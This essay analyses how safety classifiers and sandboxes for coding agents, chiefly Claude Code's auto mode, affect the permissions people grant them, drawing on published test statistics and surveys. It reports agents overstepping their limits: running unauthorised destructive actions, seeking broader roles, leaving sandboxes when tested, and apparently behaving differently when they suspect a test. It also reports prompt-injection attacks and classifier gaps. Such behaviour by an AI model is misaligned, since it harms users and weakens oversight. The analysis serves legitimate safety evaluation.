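The classifier starts with a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If that flags the action, the classifier reviews it again, this time reasoning in writing. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read, so neither those explanations nor instructions planted in that text can influence it directly. When it blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

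Anthropic ran the first tests itself and published the results in March 2026, when auto mode was a preview.

| What Anthropic tested | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases of an agent overreaching | 52 | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Ordinary actions from its own staff's sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% blocked |

The 17% and the 5.7% belong in different rows. The 17% is based on about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic could also have made it lower by using the quick judgement alone, which missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second look cut false alarms about twentyfold but let more than twice as much overreach through.

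In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", meaning tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a two-week pilot in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the attacks that succeeded, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

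That figure combines the unseen attacks with those Anthropic had worked from, which would normally make the result look better than it is. The stronger classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, and newly missed about 2% of those it had caught. If the miss rate on unseen attacks also began at 12%, it ended at about 8%, so most of the improvement seems real. The attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and Anthropic cautions against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

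Whether these error rates are good depends on what auto mode replaces. It is clearly better than running with no checks, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably worse than a person who reads every prompt carefully. Few people did so in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026, so these rates apply to many people who never considered the alternatives.

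### What zero successes in 720 attempts rules out

The August announcement includes results from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside company. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 prompt-injection scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models.

A defence can stop every attack in a test and still have a nonzero failure rate. If attacks had a true success rate of $p$ and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ runs would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives an upper limit on $p$ of about $3/n$, which is 0.42% for 720 runs.

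But ten runs of one scenario are not ten separate pieces of evidence. They use the same planted text, the same task and the same model, so if one run fails the others probably will too. Statisticians allow for this by shrinking the sample:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{720}{1 + 9\rho}$$

Here ρ measures how alike the runs of one scenario are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. At ρ = 0.5 the 720 runs count as about 131 independent runs, and the upper limit is 2.3%. At ρ = 1 they count as 72, and the limit is about 4%. Anthropic's coding test suggests that ρ is well above zero. Its attacker succeeded in about 45 of 8,000 attempts, and those successes fell in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, they would have fallen in about 27.

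Even the 4% limit applies only to scenarios like those 72. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the attackers could adjust them to get past auto mode.

The test is also weak evidence that auto mode itself made the difference. With every check switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, 720 independent attempts on one model would all fail about half the time even if auto mode did nothing.

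OpenAI's results in the same test show more clearly what an automated reviewer adds, because more attacks succeeded without one. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's reviewer, a reduction of about 70%. However, Anthropic paid for the comparison, and it notes that OpenAI had since updated its reviewer. In Anthropic's own browser test, auto mode cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, which is strong evidence that it helps there.

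On 26 August 2026, an outside researcher named Rehberger published an attack that was not among the 72 scenarios. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that it got past auto mode on Opus 5 in three of five runs, and that two versions of a variant did so in three and four of five runs. These samples are tiny, and Rehberger does not offer them as a general success rate, but one working attack shows that the limit does not hold for every scenario.

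A few weeks earlier, Willison (2026) had asked for more independent confirmation in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" all day. But he has doubts about attacks in which each step looks like a normal part of the job, such as installing a package that turns out to be malicious, and he would rather keep harmful data and tools out of the agent's reach. In the firm's table, auto mode can therefore improve the mailbox row but can't make it "strong".

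### Overreach and vague instructions

Independent evidence on overreach is less favourable to auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 requests that had a clear goal but left out something important, such as which systems were in scope or how much risk was acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

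More than a third of the 253 actions were edits in the project folder, which never reach the classifier. Agents that couldn't use the expected command often edited a file instead to get the same effect. *Auto mode* still had this gap in October 2026, since *Shall We Approve?* (2026) notes that such edits skip the classifier in a recent version. But the gap explains only part of the result, because the classifier also missed 70% of the overreaching actions it did review. It blocked 32% of the acceptable actions it reviewed.

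Ji and colleagues say their figure does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose difficult requests. They also ran their test in April, before the summer's improvements. A firm should still expect its own miss rate to depend on what it asks for. If auto mode encourages people to hand over longer and vaguer tasks, $p$ rises along with $E$, and the elasticity formula will understate the offset because it takes $p$ from the test results.

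Two other studies, both summarised in Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, suggest that agents often overreach when instructions are loose. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI went beyond the request in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, while OpenHands, which asks permission to continue, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. Removing one sentence about getting the user's consent raised Claude Code's rate from 0% to 17.1%. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs on deliberately incomplete requests broke at least one limit. Sometimes the agent ran the right command on the wrong server, which a sandbox prevents only if it blocks access to that server.

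Agents can also overreach by leaving the sandbox. In November 2026 Anthropic published Siren, a test described in Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. Anthropic's researchers built 26 sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses, left useful credentials or files outside them, and gave Claude routine maintenance work. The models ran without the safeguards the released products have. Claude Mythos 5 misused what it found in 25.8% of scenarios, and four newer models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. Telling the models the sandbox's rules made them leave it 68% to 96% less often.

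The newer models do much better on this measure, but in 43% to 67% of scenarios they considered in their reasoning that they might be in a test, compared with 29% to 36% for the two older models. The researchers could not tell whether the improvement came from training or from this suspicion. If much of the improvement came from suspicion, the newer models will overreach more often in a firm's ordinary work than they did in Siren.

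## Measuring whether users loosen permissions

A coverage table shows where a new defence reduces harm. Users can offset some of that reduction by giving the agent riskier permissions afterwards, both in the rows the defence covers and in the rows it doesn't. A firm has to measure this from its own settings and logs, because a benchmark runs the agent with permissions that the testers chose.

### Six signs of growing exposure

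A firm can record things that usually rise with exposure, but it can't measure exposure exactly because no log shows whether the person who clicked "yes" had read the request.

| Sign | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions without prompts | Share that start with auto-approval, automated review or all checks off | A supplier's new default can change it overnight |
| Standing allow-rules | New rules each week, and how broad each one is | Old rules pile up even when nobody is getting bolder |
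| Connected accounts | Which services the agent can reach | An account can stay connected and unused |
| Scope of credentials | Read or write, test or live systems, expiry date | One broad credential can replace five narrow ones, so the number falls while the reach grows |
| Length of unsupervised runs | The longest 1% and the longest 0.1% | A slower model takes longer over the same work |
| Irreversible actions | Number per week, by kind | Someone has to judge what the firm could undo |

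The firm should keep these counts separate for each row of its coverage table. Suppose it installs a stronger sandbox in March. By June its developers are running twice as many commands inside it, and two teams have connected staff mailboxes. The sandbox covers the extra commands but not the mailboxes. A single "autonomy score" would add the two together and hide the mailbox connections, which matter more.

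### What Claude Code's usage data show

The most direct public link between a defence and unsupervised action is the 84% fall in permission prompts after Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox. The software stopped asking about most actions inside the sandbox, so users did not have to loosen permissions prompt by prompt. The effect on exposure depends partly on how many of the missing prompts users would have refused. They had been refusing about 7 in every 100, so if they refused all kinds of request equally often, about six of those seven actions would now go ahead without a prompt. The real number is probably smaller, because network connections are among the riskier requests and still need someone's permission.

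Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and Anthropic's public API. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, *Measuring agent autonomy*, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 or more used it in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.) Experienced users seem to have replaced some checking in advance with watching and stepping in. These interruption rates can't be combined with the earlier figure to get a net change in exposure, because that figure counts sessions and these count turns. An interruption may also come after a harmful command has run.

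Neither trend shows that users were responding to a defence. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints Anthropic's caution that Claude Code asks for manual approval by default, so part of the rise may come from users changing the settings to suit themselves as they get to know the product. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, while warier people stopped using it.

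Only the longest Claude Code turns grew longer. Anthropic reports that the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable. A firm that tracked its average turn length would have noticed little change. Individual users could also have changed their habits without moving the median, because Claude Code was gaining users quickly and newcomers give the agent less freedom.

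Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reports that in the same study, a person appeared to be involved in about 73% of tool calls and 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 2,000 calls a day would take 16 irreversible actions. The share of irreversible calls can also fall while their number rises, if people give agents more harmless work.

### Whether models can handle more than people allow

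Run length rose smoothly, but it should have jumped with each release if better models had caused the growth. This suggested to Anthropic that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them, a gap it calls the deployment overhang.

Anthropic also compared its data with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that a model could complete five-hour tasks. In Claude Code, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures measure different things. METR's is the time a person would need for the task. A model may work much faster, so a 45-minute run could already be a five-hour task by METR's measure.

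METR's figure is also the length of task that a model completes about half the time. A firm would be unlikely to leave an agent alone on work that it fails half the time, unless failures did little harm. An agent can also finish its task while deleting something it shouldn't have, or while obeying an instruction planted by a stranger. The comparison is evidence that models could do longer tasks, but it is much weaker evidence that people could safely supervise them less. Anthropic also earns more when people use its agents more.

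If the overhang is real, it still matters for risk compensation. In Philip Trammell's model, people who give their agents much less freedom than would be useful respond most to a better defence. Some of that loosening would be welcome, since people who overestimate an agent's danger set its permissions too tight.

### Loosening with no new defence

Much of the loosening of permissions in Claude Code seems to come from the friction of answering prompts. In its August 2026 announcement about auto mode, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. So people push back when a question seems worth answering. The gap makes them look less attentive than they are, however, because most commands are harmless and people reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger.

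Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through each session, the researchers swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The agent's settings stayed the same throughout, so a settings log would have shown no change in exposure.

A growing share of users have also allowed some shell commands to run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that does this, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. The announcement doesn't make clear whether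 these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. If they cover all users, nearly half of active users had in effect allowed arbitrary commands, but if they cover only those with rules, about a quarter had.

The growth rate is also hard to interpret, because a rule stays in force until someone deletes it. The share of people with at least one rule will therefore climb even if users write new rules no faster than before. Counting new rules per session would show whether people were getting bolder.

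A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, with permission checks off. Some of these users may have turned off the checks because they were working inside a container, such as the one Anthropic provides, which would be risk compensation. Others may have run the agent without checks on an ordinary computer, giving up one protection without gaining another. Anthropic's figure does not separate these two groups, and that distinction would matter most here.

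Some indirect evidence suggests that sandboxes explain only part of users' loose permissions. In an informal survey for *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper introducing a sandbox for Macs, 26 of 68 coding-agent users were running their agents in a sandbox and 35 never had. Of the people without one, 60% had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. The respondents came from the author's professional network, a start-up community and a university course, and a third worked in security, so sandboxes may be even less common among ordinary users. The survey did not cover how loosely each person set permissions.

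In an earlier post, Anthropic described the sandbox and bypass mode as two ways to avoid approval fatigue. The sandbox is safe but takes effort to maintain because each new capability needs configuring, while turning off the prompts takes one setting. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. A new defence could reduce exposure for those engineers by drawing them back from having no checks, but it would increase exposure for a colleague who had been reading every prompt.

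More use also means more exposure, even if permissions don't change. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Someone who uses an agent for 20 hours sees far more permission prompts than someone who uses it for two, and so has more reason to write a rule. A firm should therefore record both total exposure, which determines risk, and exposure per hour, which is closer to how people set permissions.

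Among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, those using it shipped about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. That increase could measure how much more work people hand over once a classifier is monitoring the agent. But the most enthusiastic teams may have switched first, and they would have shipped more anyway.

### What developers say about their own choices

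Researchers can ask about motives in surveys, which logs don't record. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 107 others about permissions. Of those surveyed, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission when the agent was in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55.1% when safeguards constrained risky actions. These answers are the closest thing to an admission of risk compensation. Three interviewees paid less attention to requests when they had a sandbox, but they let the agent act freely only within its workspace and still required approval for anything beyond it.

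That response stays within the area the sandbox covers, which is how containment should work. Respondents also set limits that a sandbox seems unlikely to change. For example, 58.9% would never let an agent into their email or other personal information, and 61.7% would never give it sensitive data. If they keep to these limits, few will open their email to an agent because its sandbox improved. But people may abandon their stated limits under deadline pressure. A third of the same respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and one interviewee described shipping code without reading it when it was due in three hours.

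These answers can't be used to estimate ε, the elasticity of exposure, because "more likely" gives the direction of the response but not its size. They also come from volunteers choosing among options that the researchers wrote. Still, more people picked isolation than safeguards, which fits the earlier expectation that users respond more to containment than to robustness.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 64% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review, including 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files and 36% for using the internet or connected tools. The share approving at least one kind of action this way was nearly as high, at 61%, among developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote.

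Wu and colleagues' most useful finding on risk compensation is a null result. If protection leads people to grant more autonomy, developers with more safeguards should report granting more of it. The study compared autonomy in 11 kinds of development work with ten safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access, and found no statistically significant correlation in any of the 110 pairings. It was testing whether people who grant more autonomy compensate with more safeguards, but either behavior would have produced the same correlation.

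This is mild evidence against a strong response. Careful developers probably install more safeguards and also grant less autonomy, which could hide any tendency for safeguards to make people loosen permissions. With about 200 respondents and so many comparisons, the survey would also have missed weak links.

In 48 of 77 pairings, developers who gave agents more freedom also approved actions without close review more often, so the signs in the table above tend to rise together. Among developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often skipped close review for some kind of action, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Telling staff about the dangers may not be enough to keep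 permissions tight.

Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers grant more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned more reliable work, 34% mentioned limits on what the agent could do, and 19% mentioned being able to undo or contain mistakes, for instance with a sandbox. One developer would allow much more if agents could hardly do serious damage without anyone noticing, a condition that better containment would meet. But since most answers mentioned reliability, if permissions loosen after a release that improves both the model and its sandbox, the better model may be the main reason.

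All of this evidence is self-reported. Wu and colleagues did not ask about standing allow-rules, and they note that approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be reasonable.

Developers who build agents for others make similar judgements. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers and had them rank the risks in their own products. Fourteen considered how robust they thought the underlying model, tools and architecture were, and those who trusted these parts tended to rank the related risks lower. One worried less about the agent making up tool calls because the team had adopted a method for structuring the model's reasoning, and because agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models".

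Trammell uses "crowding out" to mean paying less attention to a risk because the model seems to handle it. At IBM, this is hard to separate from risk compensation because many of the teams' controls limited the agent, by requiring a person to confirm its actions, giving it fewer tools, or making it follow a fixed sequence of steps. A team that drops one of these controls because the model looks robust has widened the agent's permissions. Twelve developers described a trade-off between such controls and performance, so they had a motive to drop them. Ten struggled to assess their agents' risks at all, so it is doubtful that their confidence matched how robust the agents were.

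Lee and colleagues did not follow the teams to see whether anyone loosened a control after a model improved. They spoke only to people at one company who had already worked on reducing these risks, so the participants were probably more careful than most.

### The nearest experiment

A literature search found no study that isolates the effect of a defence on the permissions people grant, though one may exist. The closest design is in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026), in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some had an AI model review actions, and some wrote a policy in advance that could allow an action, block it or prompt the person to decide.

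Writing a policy gave people more control but less protection. Among the first 94 participants, who were randomly assigned to groups, the policy group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action, and 19 points less than the group with automated review. The prompts that remained seem to be part of the reason.

| Group | Overreaching actions shown in prompts | Share that participants approved |
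|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | 238 | 40.3% |
| Automated review | 308 | 46.1% |
| Own policy | 199 | 66.8% |

People may have relaxed because they thought their policy protected them. But under a policy, people review only the actions its writer was unsure about, so the three groups were not judging the same actions, and the researchers do not attribute the approval rates to the policy. The difference between the first two groups is also small enough to be due to chance. More importantly, the experiment compares ways of supervising an agent, and no participant received a stronger defence and then chose what to let the agent do.

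### A design that would isolate the effect

Each possible cause of looser permissions should leave a different pattern in the data.

| Cause | When and where permissions would loosen |
|---|---|
| A new defence | After it arrives, mostly among people who know about it |
| Friction | As people see more prompts, with or without a new defence |
| A more capable model | From the date of its release, in every group |
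| A supplier's new default | From the date of the change, mostly among people who never chose a setting |
| Experience | As each person gains sessions, whatever the date |

To tell them apart, a supplier or a large employer could introduce a defence to different teams on randomly chosen dates, keep every team on the same version of the model, and log the six signs of exposure for some weeks before and several months after. Teams are a better unit than individuals because colleagues talk to one another and share repositories, which contain some of the rules. Comparing each team with its own past also removes a good deal of noise, since differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy in the survey by Wu and colleagues, while the kind of work explained 2.1%.

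For a new classifier against prompt injection, the trial would need three groups:

1. Teams that keep the old classifier for now.
2. Teams that get the new one without an announcement.
3. Teams that get the new one along with its test results.

If the third group loosens permissions more than the second, the difference is due to knowing about the defence. The second group might still respond a little, for example if it saw fewer incidents. The study doesn't need to deceive anyone, because suppliers routinely update classifiers without telling anyone.

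People notice a sandbox, so testing one needs a different version of the trial. To separate the effect of protection from that of convenience, one group would get the sandbox with the usual permission prompts, and another would get it without them. If teams that still answer every prompt connect more accounts, they are responding to the protection. If only the teams without prompts connect more accounts, the likelier cause is the time saved or a weaker habit of checking.

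The analysis could use this equation:

$$\ln E_{it} = a_i + b_t + \beta D_{it} + u_{it}$$

$E_{it}$ is the exposure of team $i$ in week $t$. $a_i$ is the team's usual level, and $b_t$ captures whatever affected every team that week, such as a holiday. $D_{it}$ is 1 once the team has the defence and 0 before, and $u_{it}$ is everything left over. β is the number to estimate. If exposure rises by 30%, β is about 0.26. If the defence has also cut the failure rate tenfold, ε is β divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 0.11. The extra exposure would then cancel about 3% of the safety gain.

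That conversion works only for rows the defence covers. The uncovered rows are the best place to look for a response, for the same reason that researchers looked at pedestrian deaths after seat-belt laws. A sandbox removes prompts for shell commands by design, so a fall in those prompts doesn't show what users chose. Teams still decide for themselves whether to connect a mailbox, so if more teams with the new sandbox connect one, that does reflect their choice.

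The trial would have to run for months because Trammell expects slow responses, while there are hints in Jardine's antivirus survey of a strong early response that fades. Some teams should go without the defence until the end to serve as a comparison group. Teams that received it earlier would be a poor substitute because their behaviour may still be changing.

The main obstacle is sample size. Suppose 20% of teams would connect a mailbox without the defence and 30% would with it. A simple comparison needs about 290 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A firm with 50 teams could reliably detect only a jump from 20% to about 55%. Most employers therefore can't answer the question alone, and would do better to track their own exposure and leave the experiment to suppliers, who have data on thousands of teams.

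Many firms would have to start keeping records before they could measure whether users loosen permissions. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited what their agents did.

Anthropic has already produced something like a staggered rollout. It made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, while Enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud providers still had to opt in. If Anthropic published the figures, researchers could start by comparing how many accounts and credentials each group connected before and after that date. This would be a weaker test than a randomised one because Enterprise customers have administrators who set policy, and Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max and Team customers for the classifier a week before the switch. Customers who still had to opt in could also read Anthropic's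 announcement that auto mode was safer than manual review.

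## Checking how developers and employers change the defaults

A developer who writes an allow-rule loosens permissions for one person or project. A supplier that loosens the default does so for every customer who never picked a setting, and an employer can do the same for its whole staff. These few decisions may add more exposure than all the choices of individual users.

The available figures suggest this, although they measure different things. Experienced Claude Code users turn on full auto-approval in about twice the share of sessions that new users do, while Anthropic's sandbox cut permission prompts to about a sixth. According to Vorwerck's (2026) article for Anthropic, *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under auto mode than under the old default. That figure dates from early August, when auto mode was still optional, so it may partly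 reflect people choosing auto mode for long tasks.

Defaults also affect people who would not have loosened permissions themselves. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A new default loosens permissions for the other 38% too. Vonk (2026) had moved all his own work into auto mode in June, knowing what he had switched on and accepting the consequences. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, he points out that a default also applies to people who never thought about it.

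### What Anthropic lets its own agents reach

Anthropic's 2026 account of its own staff is the clearest admission that safeguards and access have grown together. A year earlier, the company would have "rejected out of hand" giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. That access is now routine, and Anthropic says it makes its developers more productive. Better safeguards and training have steadily lowered the chance of a failure, while the theoretical blast radius "only grows".

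In the risk formula, $p$ has fallen and the largest possible $h$ has risen. Anthropic gives no figure for either, so outsiders can't tell which change was bigger.

The admission doesn't prove that the safeguards caused the wider access. Growing capability would have increased access even with the old safeguards. But Anthropic makes adoption conditional on the products being safe enough, and writes in the same article that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight". A company that reasons this way will deliberately loosen permissions when its defences improve.

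Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- An employee asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude reached for a role with full control of the account.
- In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

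Anthropic rightly presents these as successes for the classifier. The third also suggests that the agent had broad access, because with narrower permissions the deletions would have failed whatever the classifier decided.

### How auto mode became the default

Auto mode went from an optional preview to the starting mode on every Claude Code plan in just over six months.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
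|---|---|
| 24 March | Preview on the Team plan; developers have to turn it on |
| Early June | Customers using Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud can opt in |
| 10 July | General availability |
| 14 August | Default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 25 September | Default for interactive sessions through those clouds |
| 28 September | Default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan |
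| 22 October | Anthropic announces it as the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team |

Anthropic changed the default for Enterprise customers 45 days after it did so for the first plans. It had left Enterprise and cloud customers out in August to give their administrators time to review the change. According to Anthropic's change log, the new default applies only where nobody has configured a permission mode. A later release extended it to scripted sessions through cloud providers, which often run with nobody watching.

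Comparing the plans that switched in August with those that had not would give researchers about six weeks of data, which is too little to detect the slow responses that Philip Trammell expects.

A firm can also miss the change in its own records. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that auto mode is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code onwards. If an Enterprise customer has never set a default, two of its developers can start in different modes because only one has updated. A log of settings changes would not show this, because neither developer changed a setting. The firm has to record the mode in which each session starts, or set the default centrally.

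Anthropic's advice changed along with the default. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called manual approval "a safe default" and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. By August, Anthropic was arguing that auto mode was safer than the way most people answer approval prompts, citing the experiment in which paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. It now advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The experiment is a good reason to prefer auto mode's classifier to a tired reviewer, but not to drop isolation, which limits the damage when the classifier misses something.

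Anthropic's documentation still lists manual approval as the best mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, but someone who opens an unfamiliar repository now starts in a different mode and has to know to switch to manual approval.

The evidence supports the October extension less well. Anthropic says the data in its August announcement are specific to Claude Code, though it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products. Many users of the other apps don't write code, and an error rate measured on shell commands is weak evidence of how often the classifier would let a wrong email go out.

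Some changes tightened permissions instead. On 23 September, Anthropic made read-only and sandboxed shell commands wait for the classifier too, in cases where the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers. Five days later, it added an option that lets a user approve one read outside the project folder and still be asked about the next.

On 4 November, Claude Code still asked users before it turned on "mods", which are add-ons that the agent can write during a session, and Anthropic added a record of the users' answers. From 9 November, Claude Code turned mods on without asking in auto and bypass modes, even where administrators had forbidden commands outside the sandbox. Deny rules and company policy still apply to what the mods do.

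Several new restrictions, by contrast, are optional. Since 30 October, firms have been able to make Claude's file-editing tools refuse, in every mode, to write outside the project folder. Since 6 November, they have also been able to make Claude Code deny any action that would otherwise wait for a person's approval. A firm that never reads the change log gets the looser defaults without these restrictions.

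### Loosening the containment itself

In the first version of Claude Cowork, the agent's control loop ran inside the virtual machine. This loop is the program that sends text to the model and carries out the model's decisions. Unlike in Claude Code, no outside process could grant an exception.

Anthropic then moved the loop onto the user's computer so that Claude could still answer and help find the fault when the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic says this had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks the agent's code can reach.

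This argument holds for code the agent writes. It doesn't show whether the new outside loop can grant exceptions, the weakness Anthropic had identified in Claude Code. A flaw in the loop would also now be a flaw in a program on the user's computer.

Anthropic also moved locally installed connectors out of the virtual machine. Inside it, they were harder to audit and tended to break when it updated, and some could not work at all because they had to communicate with programs on the user's computer. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which to allow. Its claim of minimal impact applied only to the loop.

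The move matters more if attackers can reach trusted software through a confined agent. Ziv Karliner reports in an SC Media commentary that his team presented seven cases in which that kind of interaction broke the intended boundary in popular coding tools. Karliner runs Pillar Security, so he has an interest in the problem looking serious, and he does not say that Cowork was among the seven.

Anthropic redesigned Cowork to fix reliability, not in response to a better defence, so the redesign isn't risk compensation. It can be worse for an employer, though, since one that opened more folders to Cowork because of the virtual machine would keep those permissions after the redesign removed part of the protection.

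Anthropic is also giving the agent to people who had only a chat assistant. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026) reports that the merged product starts each conversation as a chat and moves it to an isolated sandbox on Anthropic's servers when the task needs code or files. The product was off at first for existing Enterprise customers and was due to be turned on by default on 16 November. The sandbox keeps the agent's code off the employee's computer, but the number of people using an agent could still rise sharply without any of them asking for one.

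### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI has also replaced many human approvals with an automated reviewer, but this reviewer checks actions that would cross a sandbox's boundary. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described Codex as working by default inside a sandbox with the network off. Calls to connected apps always need approval if the app labels them as destructive.

Until April 2026, the main alternative was Full Access, which removes the sandbox's limits. OpenAI then added Auto-review, in which a second agent judges each request to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven,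 and only three ended with Codex stopping to ask the user. Overall, Codex sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the limits on folders and the network stay the same. The description is accurate about what the agent can reach on its own, but Auto-review also let 713 actions run that would otherwise have waited for a person to review them.

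The case for the change is much the same as Anthropic's. Trębacz and colleagues argue that prompts drove users to Full Access or to very broad rules, so a looser official setting could keep them from those riskier choices. Whether it does depends on which setting Auto-review's users had before. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review accounts for most token usage in the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI, and that its share is growing, but they don't report those users' previous settings.

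They also want agents to eventually have the same level of permissions as employees. They wrote in April that this had not happened yet, and joked in a footnote that the "far future" might mean late 2026.

OpenAI tightened one Codex permission setting and loosened another in August, according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), a post on a personal blog. The company removed a shortcut called `--full-auto`, so users now have to spell out the sandbox and approval settings they want. It also retired a policy that asked users about every command that changed something, even when the sandbox already restricted the command. Security teams had used those prompts as a second layer of protection in case the sandbox failed, so the case for removing them depends on the sandbox being reliable.

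Microsoft's GitHub Copilot has been more conservative. Thomas reports in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement* that Copilot's assisted mode became generally available on 26 October. In this mode, a language model lets clearly safe requests through and leaves the rest for a person to review. Users or their employers have to turn the mode on. A company can also forbid the "Allow All" setting while keeping assisted mode. If the chosen mode isn't available, the session goes back to manual approval.

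Companies that run Claude through Google's or Microsoft's cloud still got auto mode by default in September, because the setting comes with Anthropic's program, not the cloud service.

### What employers did with auto mode

The most detailed accounts from employers are in Vorwerck's article, which covers three customers that Anthropic chose. These accounts show how a firm reasons, but a customer that had loosened permissions and regretted it would be unlikely to appear in the article.

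Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, built his own approval system before auto mode existed. It passed each action to a small model, approved the 90% that were routine, and sent anything sensitive to a colleague on Slack. He shelved it when auto mode arrived. Nuro thus replaced a system that sent sensitive actions to a person with one that mostly leaves them to a classifier, although its engineers still block the most dangerous commands outright.

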